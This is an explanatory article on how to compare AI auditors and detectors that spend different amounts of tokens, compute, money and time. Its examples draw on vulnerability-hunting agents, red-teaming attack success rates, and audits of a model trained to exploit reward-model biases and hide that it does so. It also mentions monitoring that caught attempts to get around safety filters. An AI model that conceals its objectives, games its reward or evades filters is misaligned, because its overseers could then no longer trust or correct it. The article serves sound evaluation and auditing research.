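# Comparing AI auditors and detectors that spend different amounts of compute, text, money and time

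## What AI auditors measure and what they spend

An AI auditor is an AI system that searches material for faults and reports the ones it finds. The material can be a program's source code, another language model's answers, a full log of what an AI agent did during a task, or the text a paid online service returns. An auditor includes its tools and instructions as well as its model, since they also affect what it finds. A detector only labels items as faulty or clean.

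Researchers commonly rank auditors by the share of known faults each one finds. But a system that goes through the same code ten times will generally find more faults than one that goes through it once, and it will also use more text, computing and money. Comparing two auditors therefore means comparing the resources they used as well as the faults they found, and those resources are measured in several units that are hard to convert into one another.

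### Four kinds of auditor

Much of the current work concerns software security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that the AI company Anthropic used to search open-source programs for flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container (an isolated computing environment) and give the agent a short prompt to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It then either states that it found nothing or produces a report with a working demonstration of the flaw. To spread the effort, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting, and separate agents start on the highest-rated files. A final agent reads the reports and filters out the trivial ones.

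Other auditors question a language model to uncover a behaviour that it conceals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent to do this on models with deliberately implanted habits. Some detectors look for misconduct in logs of an agent's actions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) presents one that can judge an action before the agent carries it out.

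A statistical test can also serve as an auditor. Customers often reach a language model through an API, which takes in a request and returns text, and they cannot see which model wrote the answer. A provider could save money by passing some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from TokenRhythm Technologies, checks for this substitution. The auditor sends a batch of prompts, collects the answers, and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which shifts the surprise scores of all the answers together, so the test first adjusts for this common shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected, and raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings would normally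 produce.

Companies already rely on such systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an automated audit of the model's behaviour before release, along with monitoring of its use inside the company. The monitoring caught attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered.

### What counts as finding a fault

The detection rate is the share of known faults that an auditor finds. It is also called recall, the true-positive rate or, in statistics, the power of a test. Measuring it requires knowing how many faults there are, so researchers plant faults or reuse ones already documented. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that the auditor wrongly flags. Precision is the share of the auditor's reports that are correct.

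Suppose a collection of 1,000 files contains 100 faulty ones, and a detector flags 40 of the faulty files and 9 of the 900 clean ones. Its detection rate is 40%, its false-alarm rate is 1%, and its precision is about 82%, because 40 of its 49 reports are correct. The false-alarm rate is harder to calculate for an agent that searches a whole program than for a detector that checks logs or files, because it is unclear whether to count functions, lines or possible attacks as the clean items. Researchers therefore tend to report precision instead.

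Precision is also the only one of these measures that is easy to get outside the laboratory. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the software flaws its models have found. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That precision applies only to the reviewed reports. Anthropic gives priority to severe findings, so the remaining 31,590 may well differ in quality. The detection rate is unknown, since nobody knows how many flaws those programs contain.

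The result also depends on who judges the reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, analysed 34 of the reports he received from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, so precision on his project was at most 44%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the dashboard's confirmed findings include real bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix because they fall outside the project's security concerns. The number of reports can also be much larger than the number of distinct faults. The magazine cites Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger.

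Duplicates matter even more when an auditor checks the same material repeatedly. A pass is one complete run of an auditor over the material. Coverage is the share of the known faults that at least one of several passes finds. Different passes can find the same faults, so adding up their counts can overstate coverage. For example, two passes that each find 40 of 100 known faults may together cover between 40 and 80 of them.

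In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran language-model auditors five times over the same JavaScript code with the same prompt. They compared the reports with the findings of a conventional code scanner made by Snyk, their employer. When Anthropic's Claude found something the scanner had also found, it usually found it in every pass, as it did for 134 of 158 such findings. Of the 161 distinct reports that matched nothing in the scanner's list, 80 appeared in only one pass and 22 in all five. Extra passes therefore added many new reports. Some may be real flaws that the scanner missed and others mistakes, but counting unmatched reports doesn't show which are which.

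### Tokens, computation, price and time

Language models process text in tokens, which are often a word or part of a word. A model reads input tokens, which include its instructions, the code or log it is examining and the results of its earlier commands, and it writes output tokens. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for this reasoning although they may not see it. *Token Inflation* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which returned a short summary of their reasoning while OpenAI billed for all of it.

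Two auditors that use the same total number of tokens can have quite different bills, because cached input, ordinary input and output have different prices. An agent works in turns, and the model needs the whole conversation so far at each turn, so it receives the same text repeatedly. Providers store the part that the model has already processed and charge much less for reusing it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prices for Claude Opus 4.7, per million tokens, as $5 for ordinary input, $25 for output and $0.50 for input read from the cache. (Putting text into the cache costs $6.25 or $10, depending on how long it stays there.) A typical audit in that paper, which checks the tasks of AI benchmarks for errors, reads between 100,000 and 600,000 cached tokens. Reading 400,000 cached tokens costs $0.20, compared with $2 for the same amount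 of ordinary input and $0.25 for only 10,000 output tokens.

Computation is the arithmetic that the hardware performs. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per token for each parameter (a number adjusted in training) that it uses. A model that uses 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 20 billion operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion needs ten times as many for the same text, a difference that token counts don't reflect.

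Wall-clock time is the time from the start of an audit to its end. It depends on how much work there is and how the operator arranges it. Ten passes run in parallel can finish as quickly as one, although they use ten times the tokens.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) measured several code auditors on whole software projects. RepoAudit could consume more than 225 million input tokens and 38 million output tokens on a single project. It cost $172.77 per project on average and took a little over 800 minutes at most. LLMDFA cost $61.60 on average for a Java project but took about 2,000 minutes. The projects differed, so the figures don't directly compare the two tools, but they show that a cheaper audit can take longer.

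### Detection as a function of budget

A detection rate describes an auditor at a particular budget. D(b) is the detection rate an auditor reaches with budget b, where b is an amount of a named resource, such as tokens, dollars, hours or requests. A statement such as "this auditor finds 40% of faults" is incomplete without the budget.

In *API-TAIL*, the budget is the number of requests. In one setting, the provider answers 10% of requests with an older release of the advertised model. The test detects this with probability 0.33 when it sends 200 requests and 0.62 when it sends 400. The method is the same in both cases, but someone who saw the two figures separately might think they came from a weak test and a strong one.

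A larger budget does not always help, though. When the substitute comes from a different family of models, the same test catches it almost every time with 200 requests, so another 200 add almost nothing. In one of the other settings, it catches nothing with either 200 or 400 requests. D(b) depends on the faults as well as the auditor, so D(b) measured on easy faults is a poor guide to how the auditor will do on hard ones.

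An auditor can also choose a detection rate first and then work out the budget needed to reach it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) do this in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. Their test asks a service for random digits and strings, which each model produces with its own recognisable biases. They first run the test on known models, measure how fast the errors shrink as queries accumulate, and use this to set the number of queries before they contact the suspect service. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of substituted answers, so catching a provider that swaps one request in twenty takes about twice as many queries as catching one that swaps one in ten.

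An agent's success also depends on how much it can spend, though the function is harder to determine. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of hacking challenges at a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% at $2.10. These challenges are puzzles with a known answer rather than planted faults, and the dollar figures leave out costs such as servers and staff time.

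The budget has to include failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran their agent about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. For the whole search, which also produced several dozen other findings, b is close to $20,000.

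An auditor that spends more money is not necessarily more thorough. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave several agents the same ten tasks, each of which required producing an input that crashes a program. Two of the agents, OpenCode and Cybench, used the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with different tools and different ways of handling the conversation. OpenCode succeeded on all ten tasks for $8.58 in total, while Cybench succeeded on five for $49.34. Each agent had only one run per task, so a difference of one or two tasks would mean little, but these agents differed by five. D(b) describes what one particular auditor does with its budget, and another auditor may achieve far less with a larger budget.

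### Two auditors and one hundred faults

In a hypothetical example, researchers plant 100 faults in a codebase and run two auditors on it. Auditor A makes one pass, while Auditor B makes ten in parallel and pools the results, so B's score counts every fault found in any of its ten passes. This example leaves out false alarms for now.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1 | 10, in parallel |
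| Faults found, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Tokens | 2 million | 20 million |
| Price | $10 | $30 |
| Wall-clock time | 1 hour | half an hour |
| Faults per million tokens | 20 | 3 |
| Faults per dollar | 4 | 2 |
| Faults per hour | 40 | 120 |

B has a higher detection rate than A and finds three times as many faults per hour. A finds twice as many per dollar and almost seven times as many per token. B uses ten times as many tokens as A but costs only three times as much, which can easily happen when ten passes read the same code and much of the input comes from the cache.

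Real auditors show the same kind of split. Lu and Chen also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with various add-ons, and with two of them it succeeded on all ten tasks. With the one that suggests likely flaws in advance, it took about 50 minutes and cost $24.75. With the one that reports how much of the program each trial input has reached, it took about 3 hours and 40 minutes and cost $17.00. The better choice depends on whether the user is short of time or money.

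The choice is harder in the invented case because the detection rates differ too. The table gives only one value of D(b) for each auditor, at 2 million tokens for A and 20 million for B. It doesn't show what A would find in ten passes or B in one.

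## Why a raw detection rate can mislead

In the example above, Auditor B found 60 of the 100 planted faults and Auditor A found 40, so it is tempting to conclude that B is the better auditor. The argument against that conclusion has three premises:

1. The number of faults an auditor finds depends on its budget.
2. A and B had different budgets. A spent $10 and 2 million tokens, while B spent $30 and 20 million.
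3. The conclusion is about the auditors themselves, rather than about what each one did with the budget it happened to have.

If all of these are true, the gap of 20 faults doesn't by itself support the conclusion. B may well be the better auditor, but the same gap could appear if the two were equally good, or if A were better. For instance, ten pooled passes of A would usually score higher than a single pass of A.

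### The effect of repetition

Let p be the probability that one pass of an auditor finds a particular fault. If the passes are independent, k of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten passes find the fault about 89% of the time when p = 0.2, but only about 10% of the time when p = 0.01. In the second case, reaching 90% takes 230 passes.

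Passes are independent when the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. This is a fair assumption if the same auditor starts afresh each time, but not if the passes share an earlier step. For instance, if ten agents all work from one ranking of the files, a bad ranking hurts all ten.

Now suppose A can also spend $30, as B did, which buys three passes at $10 each. A found 40 of the 100 faults in one pass, so its average p is about 0.4. If every fault has p = 0.4, three passes find each one with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, and A covers 78.4 faults on average, more than B's 60. But the average would also be 0.4 if A always found the same 40 faults and never found the other 60. In that case, three passes would still find only 40.

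This table gives A's average coverage for these two cases and two less extreme ones. A single pass finds 40 faults on average in each case.

| How hard the 100 faults are for A | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.4 | 40 | 64 | 78.4 | 99.4 |
| 80 have p = 0.5, and A never finds 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 79.9 |
| A always finds 20, 40 have p = 0.5, and A never finds 40 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
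| A always finds 40 and never finds 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Extra passes only help with faults that the auditor sometimes finds and sometimes misses. For a given average p, coverage is therefore highest when all the faults are equally hard to find, and lowest when the auditor always finds some faults and never finds the others. With three passes, A's coverage could be anywhere from 40 to 78.4. B's 60 is within that range, so we can't tell from the original results which auditor finds more for $30.

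A's 40 faults and B's 60 also don't show which auditor would find more with 2 million tokens, enough for one pass by either. B took ten passes to find its 60. If all the faults are equally hard for B, its chance p of finding a given fault in one pass is about 0.088, so one pass would find about 9 faults. If B finds the same faults every time, one pass would find all 60. A's 40 lies between 9 and 60, so either auditor could find more in a single pass.

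Running A just once more would help show how p varies between faults, because the overlap between two passes depends on that variation. If all the faults have p = 0.4, two passes have only 16 faults in common on average. If A finds the same 40 every time, they have 40 in common. The overlap can be calculated only if a study records which faults each pass found, not just each auditor's total.

Some evidence suggests that real auditors often repeat themselves. In the Snyk benchmark, most of the findings that Claude shared with the conventional scanner came up in every pass. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar tendency in other kinds of work. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started to build a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. If auditing agents choose where to look in the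 same way, some faults will have a p close to 1 and others a p close to 0, and extra passes will add less than the equal-difficulty formula predicts. Naming a branch is very different from finding a software flaw, though, so this is only a reason to measure the overlap rather than assume it.

### One response against the best of 392

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same argument about AI red teaming, in which testers try to get a language model to do things it should refuse. Researchers often summarise these tests with an attack success rate and use it to rank models and testing methods. This rate is usually the share of goals the tester achieved, rather than the share of attempts that worked. A goal is one harmful request, and some studies count it as achieved if any of many attempts succeeded. In auditing, a goal corresponds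 to a planted fault and an attempt to a pass.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. If the difference is too large to be chance, this is evidence for the new treatment. But suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. That comparison would be invalid, because more patients are alive after two years than after three whatever the treatment. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise, but the quantities still wouldn't be comparable. The comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing.

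Published research has compared success rates that came from different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues tested two methods on a version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. For the 0.89, they collected 392 responses to each request, used an automatic scorer to pick the most promising one, and checked whether it succeeded. For the 0.31, they checked a single response. If each attempt has just a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 could therefore come largely from the number of attempts.

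The established method collected far fewer responses than its rival, but it may not have used less computation, because it ran 500 steps to prepare each request before collecting that single response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to score the established method on the best of 392 of the versions it produced along the way. That would equalise the number of attempts, though not necessarily the computation.

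Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They used the 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 methods across eight models and counted a request as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked. They sent each request, unchanged, 50 times to a small version of Llama 2, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88% on that model, give or take 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%.

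The 83% and the 88% are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different judges to decide what counted as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge this, although they expect the judges to agree on most responses. The result also covers only one model, but it is still a good reason to doubt that the elaborate methods added much. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new method scored on its best of k attempts should first beat k plain repetitions. The equivalent for auditors would be to compare a new auditor with the pooled results of several passes by an old one.

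The experiment also shows the effect of unequal difficulty. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 31% for the same model when they sent each request once. If every request had a 31% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. Instead, 17% never did. (The settings and the judge differed between the two studies, so this is only a rough check.)

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues measured this more directly by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under many model settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all of the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 was much higher under some of them. Under those settings, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a 5% chance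 per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success, so the requests that gained a small chance raised the share more than the others lowered it. Two methods with the same average success rate for one attempt can therefore have very different scores after many.

Even with an equal number of attempts, measured success rates can mislead if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on different systems. In the paper's example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge assesses 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it accepts 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures from one system, and 76% and 16% from the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Comparisons of auditors have the same weakness whenever a language model decides whether a report describes one of the planted faults, since the judge may be more lenient with one auditor's style of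 report than with another's.

### From 13% to 42%

In Anthropic's work on auditing agents, the researchers raised the success rate by running more investigations. The task comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and auditors who don't know the objective try to uncover it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model's training data included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score another model's answers during training). Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One of them is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. An auditor that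 notices this preference must still find its root cause to succeed, which is that the model is exploiting what it has learned about reward models.

Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave this task to an investigator agent that can talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. A single investigation found the root cause about 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many investigations and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* also reports 42%, but gives a range of 10 to 13% for single investigations.

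The number of investigations comes from Boyer (2025), *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on the research with the same title. Boyer reports that the combining agent started with ten randomly chosen reports and that each investigation took three to eight hours. If this second-hand account is right, each attempt counted in the 42% needed 30 to 80 hours of investigation, plus the combining agent's own time. The investigations can run in parallel, so the wait could be much shorter. Boyer doesn't say how many tokens the investigations used or how much they cost. Anthropic released a transcript of one investigation, which runs to 781 turns and gives some idea of the scale.

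By the repetition formula, if each investigation succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of ten should succeed 1 − 0.87^10 of the time, or about 75%. At 10% each, the figure is about 65%. Both are far above 42%. Unequal difficulty can't explain the shortfall, because every investigation had the same model and the same hidden objective. If the ten reports came from investigations like those behind the 13%, the most likely explanation is that the combining agent often received a correct report but failed to recognise it.

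The red-teaming studies didn't have this problem, because a judge picked out or confirmed the successful response. An auditor that examines an unfamiliar model has no judge, so its user receives ten reports that may disagree and has to decide which to believe. Coverage is thus an upper limit on what the user actually learns. (Each extra pass can also add false alarms.)

The rate rose from 13% to 42% without any change to the investigator. The researchers increased the budget at least tenfold and added an agent to combine the results. Comparing that agent with a simpler use of the same ten reports, such as picking the most common explanation, would show how much it contributed. Giving a single investigator the full 30 to 80 hours would show whether ten separate investigations are better than one long one. Boyer lists fixating on early ideas among the agents' weaknesses, which is a reason to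 expect the separate investigations to do better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own agent for the same auditing task in 2026. They warn that its results are "not directly comparable" with the earlier ones, because they used a different auditor model and different surrounding software. They also changed the grader's instructions, after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from the audited model's internal workings. They can still compare their own agent with and without particular tools, since everything else stays the same.

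Auditors with different budgets often have different tasks too. In its multi-agent study, Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and let them coordinate through a shared forum. Using the Claude Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 vulnerabilities. Independent agents on the same model, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were also outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic says, the two approaches seem to use a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Anthropic still predicts that coordinated agents will outperform independent ones in future, and it may be right, but the raw counts are poor evidence for that prediction.

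### Objections to the premises

Some auditors gain nothing from a larger budget, as in the last row of the table, and for them the first premise is false. A conventional scanner that applies fixed rules to the same code will produce the same report every time. If A's detection rate is flat between $10 and $30, B's lead at $30 is real. If B would already have found 60 faults with $10, its lead at $10 is real. Either result would make the comparison valid at one budget, but it has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the two original scores.

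More budget can even make an auditor worse. In the transcript that Anthropic released, the agent found the invented research in the training data at turn 126 and named it as the root cause at turn 132. It then continued for almost 650 turns and concluded that the real cause was fabricated content across many fields, including false historical events, beekeeping and sewing, which is much broader than the cause the researchers had planted. This is only one transcript, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar across many investigations. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with more data tended to look in the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

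Unequal budgets also matter much less when the auditor with the higher score spent less. If A had found 60 faults for $10 and B had found 40 for $30, A would still be the better choice with a $30 budget, since its user could stop after one pass and keep the other $20. In Lu and Chen's comparison, OpenCode scored higher than Cybench and spent less.

Tokens, money and computation don't rise and fall together, so the second premise can be true for one of them and false for another. Anyone who says the budgets were equal needs to specify which resource they mean.

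The third premise is false for some buyers. A company that wants to scan its code every night may be choosing between two finished products, each with a number of passes set by its vendor. If one product makes ten passes and the other makes one, that difference is part of what the company is paying for. The company can reasonably conclude that B, as sold, finds more of these faults than A, but not that B's method is better. It should still ask whether three runs of A would find more for the same price. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related point about their medical example: whether a treatment is superior may depend on its side effects, cost and availability as well as on survival.

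Some findings also matter without any rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to show that a model can misbehave in a certain way. Similarly, if an auditor demonstrates a working flaw in an operating system, the maintainers need to fix it whether the search cost $50 or $20,000. But a report that an auditor found nothing means very little without the budget, because one pass will miss a fault with a detection probability of 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100.

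### Three questions that need different comparisons

People who compare detection rates may want to know which method is better, which product to buy, or what even the best-funded audit would miss. Each question needs a different experiment.

To test whether one method is better than another, a researcher should keep everything else the same, including the underlying model, the material, the judge and the budget. For example, if a new way of organising agents uses ten times the budget of a single pass of the old way, the researcher should compare it with ten pooled passes of the old way. The ranking of two methods can reverse as the budget grows, so a claim that one is better should state the budget or range of budgets it applies to.

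Buyers can compare complete products at a price they are willing to pay, without comparing the underlying methods. They need to include every charge and the time their staff will spend on the reports, and they should try each product on code like their own. The vendor's computing costs matter only to the extent that they affect the price. Buyers should not require equal token budgets, because a product that uses ten times as many tokens may still be cheaper or quicker. They should also be free to run the cheaper product several times if that fits the budget.

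The third question is which faults remain after a very thorough search, and answering it does not require equal budgets. Someone deciding whether to release a model, or to use software in a hospital, may want to spend as much as possible and use several different auditors. As the number of passes grows, an auditor's coverage approaches the share of faults with a p above zero. For A in the table, that limit is 100, 80, 60 or 40 faults, although one pass finds 40 in every case. More passes will not find the rest, but a different auditor might. In Anthropic's vulnerability search, the coordinated group used about four times as many tokens as the independent agents and found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities, but it missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found.

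## What counts as the budget

The usual units for an auditor's budget are computation, tokens, money and time, and each leaves something out. A fair comparison also requires stating how much material each auditor searched and which models the total covers, because an audit often involves several models besides the auditor's own.

### Computation

Computation comes closest to measuring the work itself. Researchers can estimate it with the earlier rule of thumb, two operations per token for each parameter the model uses, or by multiplying the processors' running time by their speed. Both methods need information that companies rarely publish about closed models. Someone who pays for an audit by a Claude or GPT model can see how many tokens it used, but not how many parameters it has or what hardware it ran on.

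The size of an open model is public, but many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a 2026 post for the security company AISLE, Fort lists DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token, and GPT-OSS-20b with 20 billion, 3.6 billion of them active. Based on active parameters, each DeepSeek token takes about ten times as much arithmetic. Comparing total sizes would wrongly give a factor of more than thirty.

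The rule of thumb is also approximate. It leaves out the extra computation needed to relate each new token to a long preceding text, and it counts all operations equally, although many people run compressed models whose less precise arithmetic takes less compute.

### Tokens

Token counts are much easier to get, since providers normally report them with every answer. They measure effort reasonably well when two auditors use the same model. When the models differ, as with DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b, a million tokens can take very different amounts of computation. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same file may count as more tokens for one than for another.

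Changing the model can also change how many tokens an audit needs. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, SimpleAudit, in which an auditor model questions a target model and a judge model grades the conversation. The tool used about 1.8 times as many tokens with GPT-5 as auditor and judge as it did with a locally run model.

Some studies count all tokens, and others only the ones that a model generates. Suppose a tool returns 10,000 tokens of text to an agent, which then takes 20 more turns. The text is part of the input at every turn, which adds 200,000 input tokens, but the agent has generated none of them. (The gap is also large when several models debate, because each has to read the others' arguments.)

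### Money

Measuring the budget in money lets evaluators add up different kinds of spending, such as the tokens of a cheap auditor, the tokens of an expensive target and the rent for a server. Money is the only unit that matters to many buyers. But it is an unreliable measure of work, because prices also depend on the provider's profit margin and competitors.

Token prices vary widely and change often. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of 16 models on 18 September 2026. A million input tokens cost $0.03 with gpt-oss-120b and $4 with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 and $1.20 for the older gpt-5.6-luna. An auditor that switched from the older model to the newer one would find at least twice as many faults per dollar if its token use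 and detection rate stayed the same.

These prices apply only to uncached text and to the cheapest range of input lengths, so an agent that keeps rereading a long conversation would be charged different rates. A study that reports costs in dollars should therefore give the date, the price list and the number of tokens of each type, so readers can recalculate the bill later. Teams that run models on their own hardware have no price list. Their costs depend on what they paid for the machines and how heavily they use them, so two teams could report quite different costs for identical audits.

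### Time

Wall-clock time matters when someone is waiting for the result, for example to release a program. It's a poor measure of work because it depends on the hardware, how busy the provider is and, above all, how much of the audit runs in parallel. Adding up the running times of all the passes corrects for parallel runs, but not for slow hardware or a busy provider.

Parallel runs can't shorten a single chain of steps. An agent has to see the result of one command before it chooses the next, so the 781 turns in the transcript that Anthropic released had to happen in order. Two auditors with the same total running time can therefore have very different waiting times, depending on how much of their work can run in parallel.

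### Material searched and the Mythos dispute

None of these units measures how much material the auditor had to search. If a program has 10,000 functions of 500 tokens each and one contains a flaw, an auditor given only the faulty function has to read 500 tokens, while an auditor given the whole program has to read 5 million and then decide which functions to report. If both have a budget of 5 million tokens, the first can read its function 10,000 times.

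This difference was central to a dispute in April 2026. Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found many serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, and had written a working attack on the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, a related system. Within days, Fort argued that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis.

For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort took the faulty function out of the program and gave it to eight models. His prompt stated that the function handles credentials that arrive over the network and that the sender's packet sets the length of those credentials. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which costs $0.11 per million tokens. The detail about length was a considerable hint, because the flaw is a buffer overflow, in which data overruns the space reserved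 for it. The OpenBSD bug was harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the full chain of errors behind it, but most of the others did not, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

AISLE has a commercial interest in this result. It runs a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which can use models from different companies, and Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. In an article about its discoveries in FreeBSD, AISLE likewise argues that defenders don't need expensive models. Fort does say clearly that his tests didn't require the models to search a whole program. He assumes that a well-designed system would already have isolated the relevant code, but isolating it is a large part of the work.

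*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanner vendor Semgrep, tested how much the isolation matters. Semgrep gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw, and then only the faulty function. Each model had eight runs per task. This table shows how often the three commercial models reported the right flaw as their main finding, even if the explanation was incomplete.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
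|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, also did better with the function than with the file. DeepSeek was inconsistent, though. In at least one run, it described the OpenBSD bug correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

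Semgrep's main claim is that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". This fits the results for whole files but is too strong for the single functions, where all three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, although none worked out every detail. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the overstatement, saying that the models mostly failed even when shown the function. Semgrep also has an interest here, since it concludes that language models work best after a conventional tool has picked out suspicious code, and it sells such a tool.

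Semgrep varied the material but ran each model only eight times, while Carlini and colleagues had run their agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a bug in one run, eight runs will all miss it 92% of the time. A fair test of Fort's claim would let the small models search the same program with the same tools until they had spent the same $20,000. At $0.11 per million tokens, that would buy about 180 billion tokens, enough to go over the code many times. Fort's best argument is about this kind of coverage. He expects many cheap searches across a whole program to find more bugs than a single expensive search aimed at a guessed location.

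AISLE's *System Over Model* came closer to such a test. The company accepted that its earlier experiment had supplied the right code and context, and reported that a simple system had since scanned a whole codebase without being told where to look. It also reported new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed. *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar's independent attempt to repeat the work, reports that AISLE found the original FreeBSD flaw again with the small model GPT-5.4-nano for under $100. Clearbluejar's own attempt used two open models on about 50 files. Both appeared to miss the flaw at first, though the author qualified this after a rerun.

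Searching fifty files is a much harder test than checking one function, but by then it was already known that this part of FreeBSD contained a serious flaw. Anthropic's agent didn't know that. Knowing where to search can save a lot of money, so we can't infer the cost of finding the flaw in the full operating system from a search of 50 well-chosen files.

The price of the tokens also doesn't include the cost of checking false alarms. When Fort gave the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in all three runs. Using this model to read the imaginary program of 10,000 functions would cost only 55 cents. But if it flagged even a tenth of the clean functions as vulnerable, someone would have to check about 1,000 false alarms, and that work would cost far more than the search.

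### Which spending to include

The spending on an audit can cover the auditor model, the target, judges, helper models, paid tools and preparation. A sensible rule is to count everything someone would have to pay for to get the same kind of report on a new program or model, including failed runs, even those in which the model returned nothing.

Under this rule, a judge that picks out the most worrying conversations for a person to read counts toward the budget, because it is part of the audit. A judge that compares the auditor's answer with the planted fault doesn't count, because it is only there for the experiment and nobody has the correct answer in a real audit.

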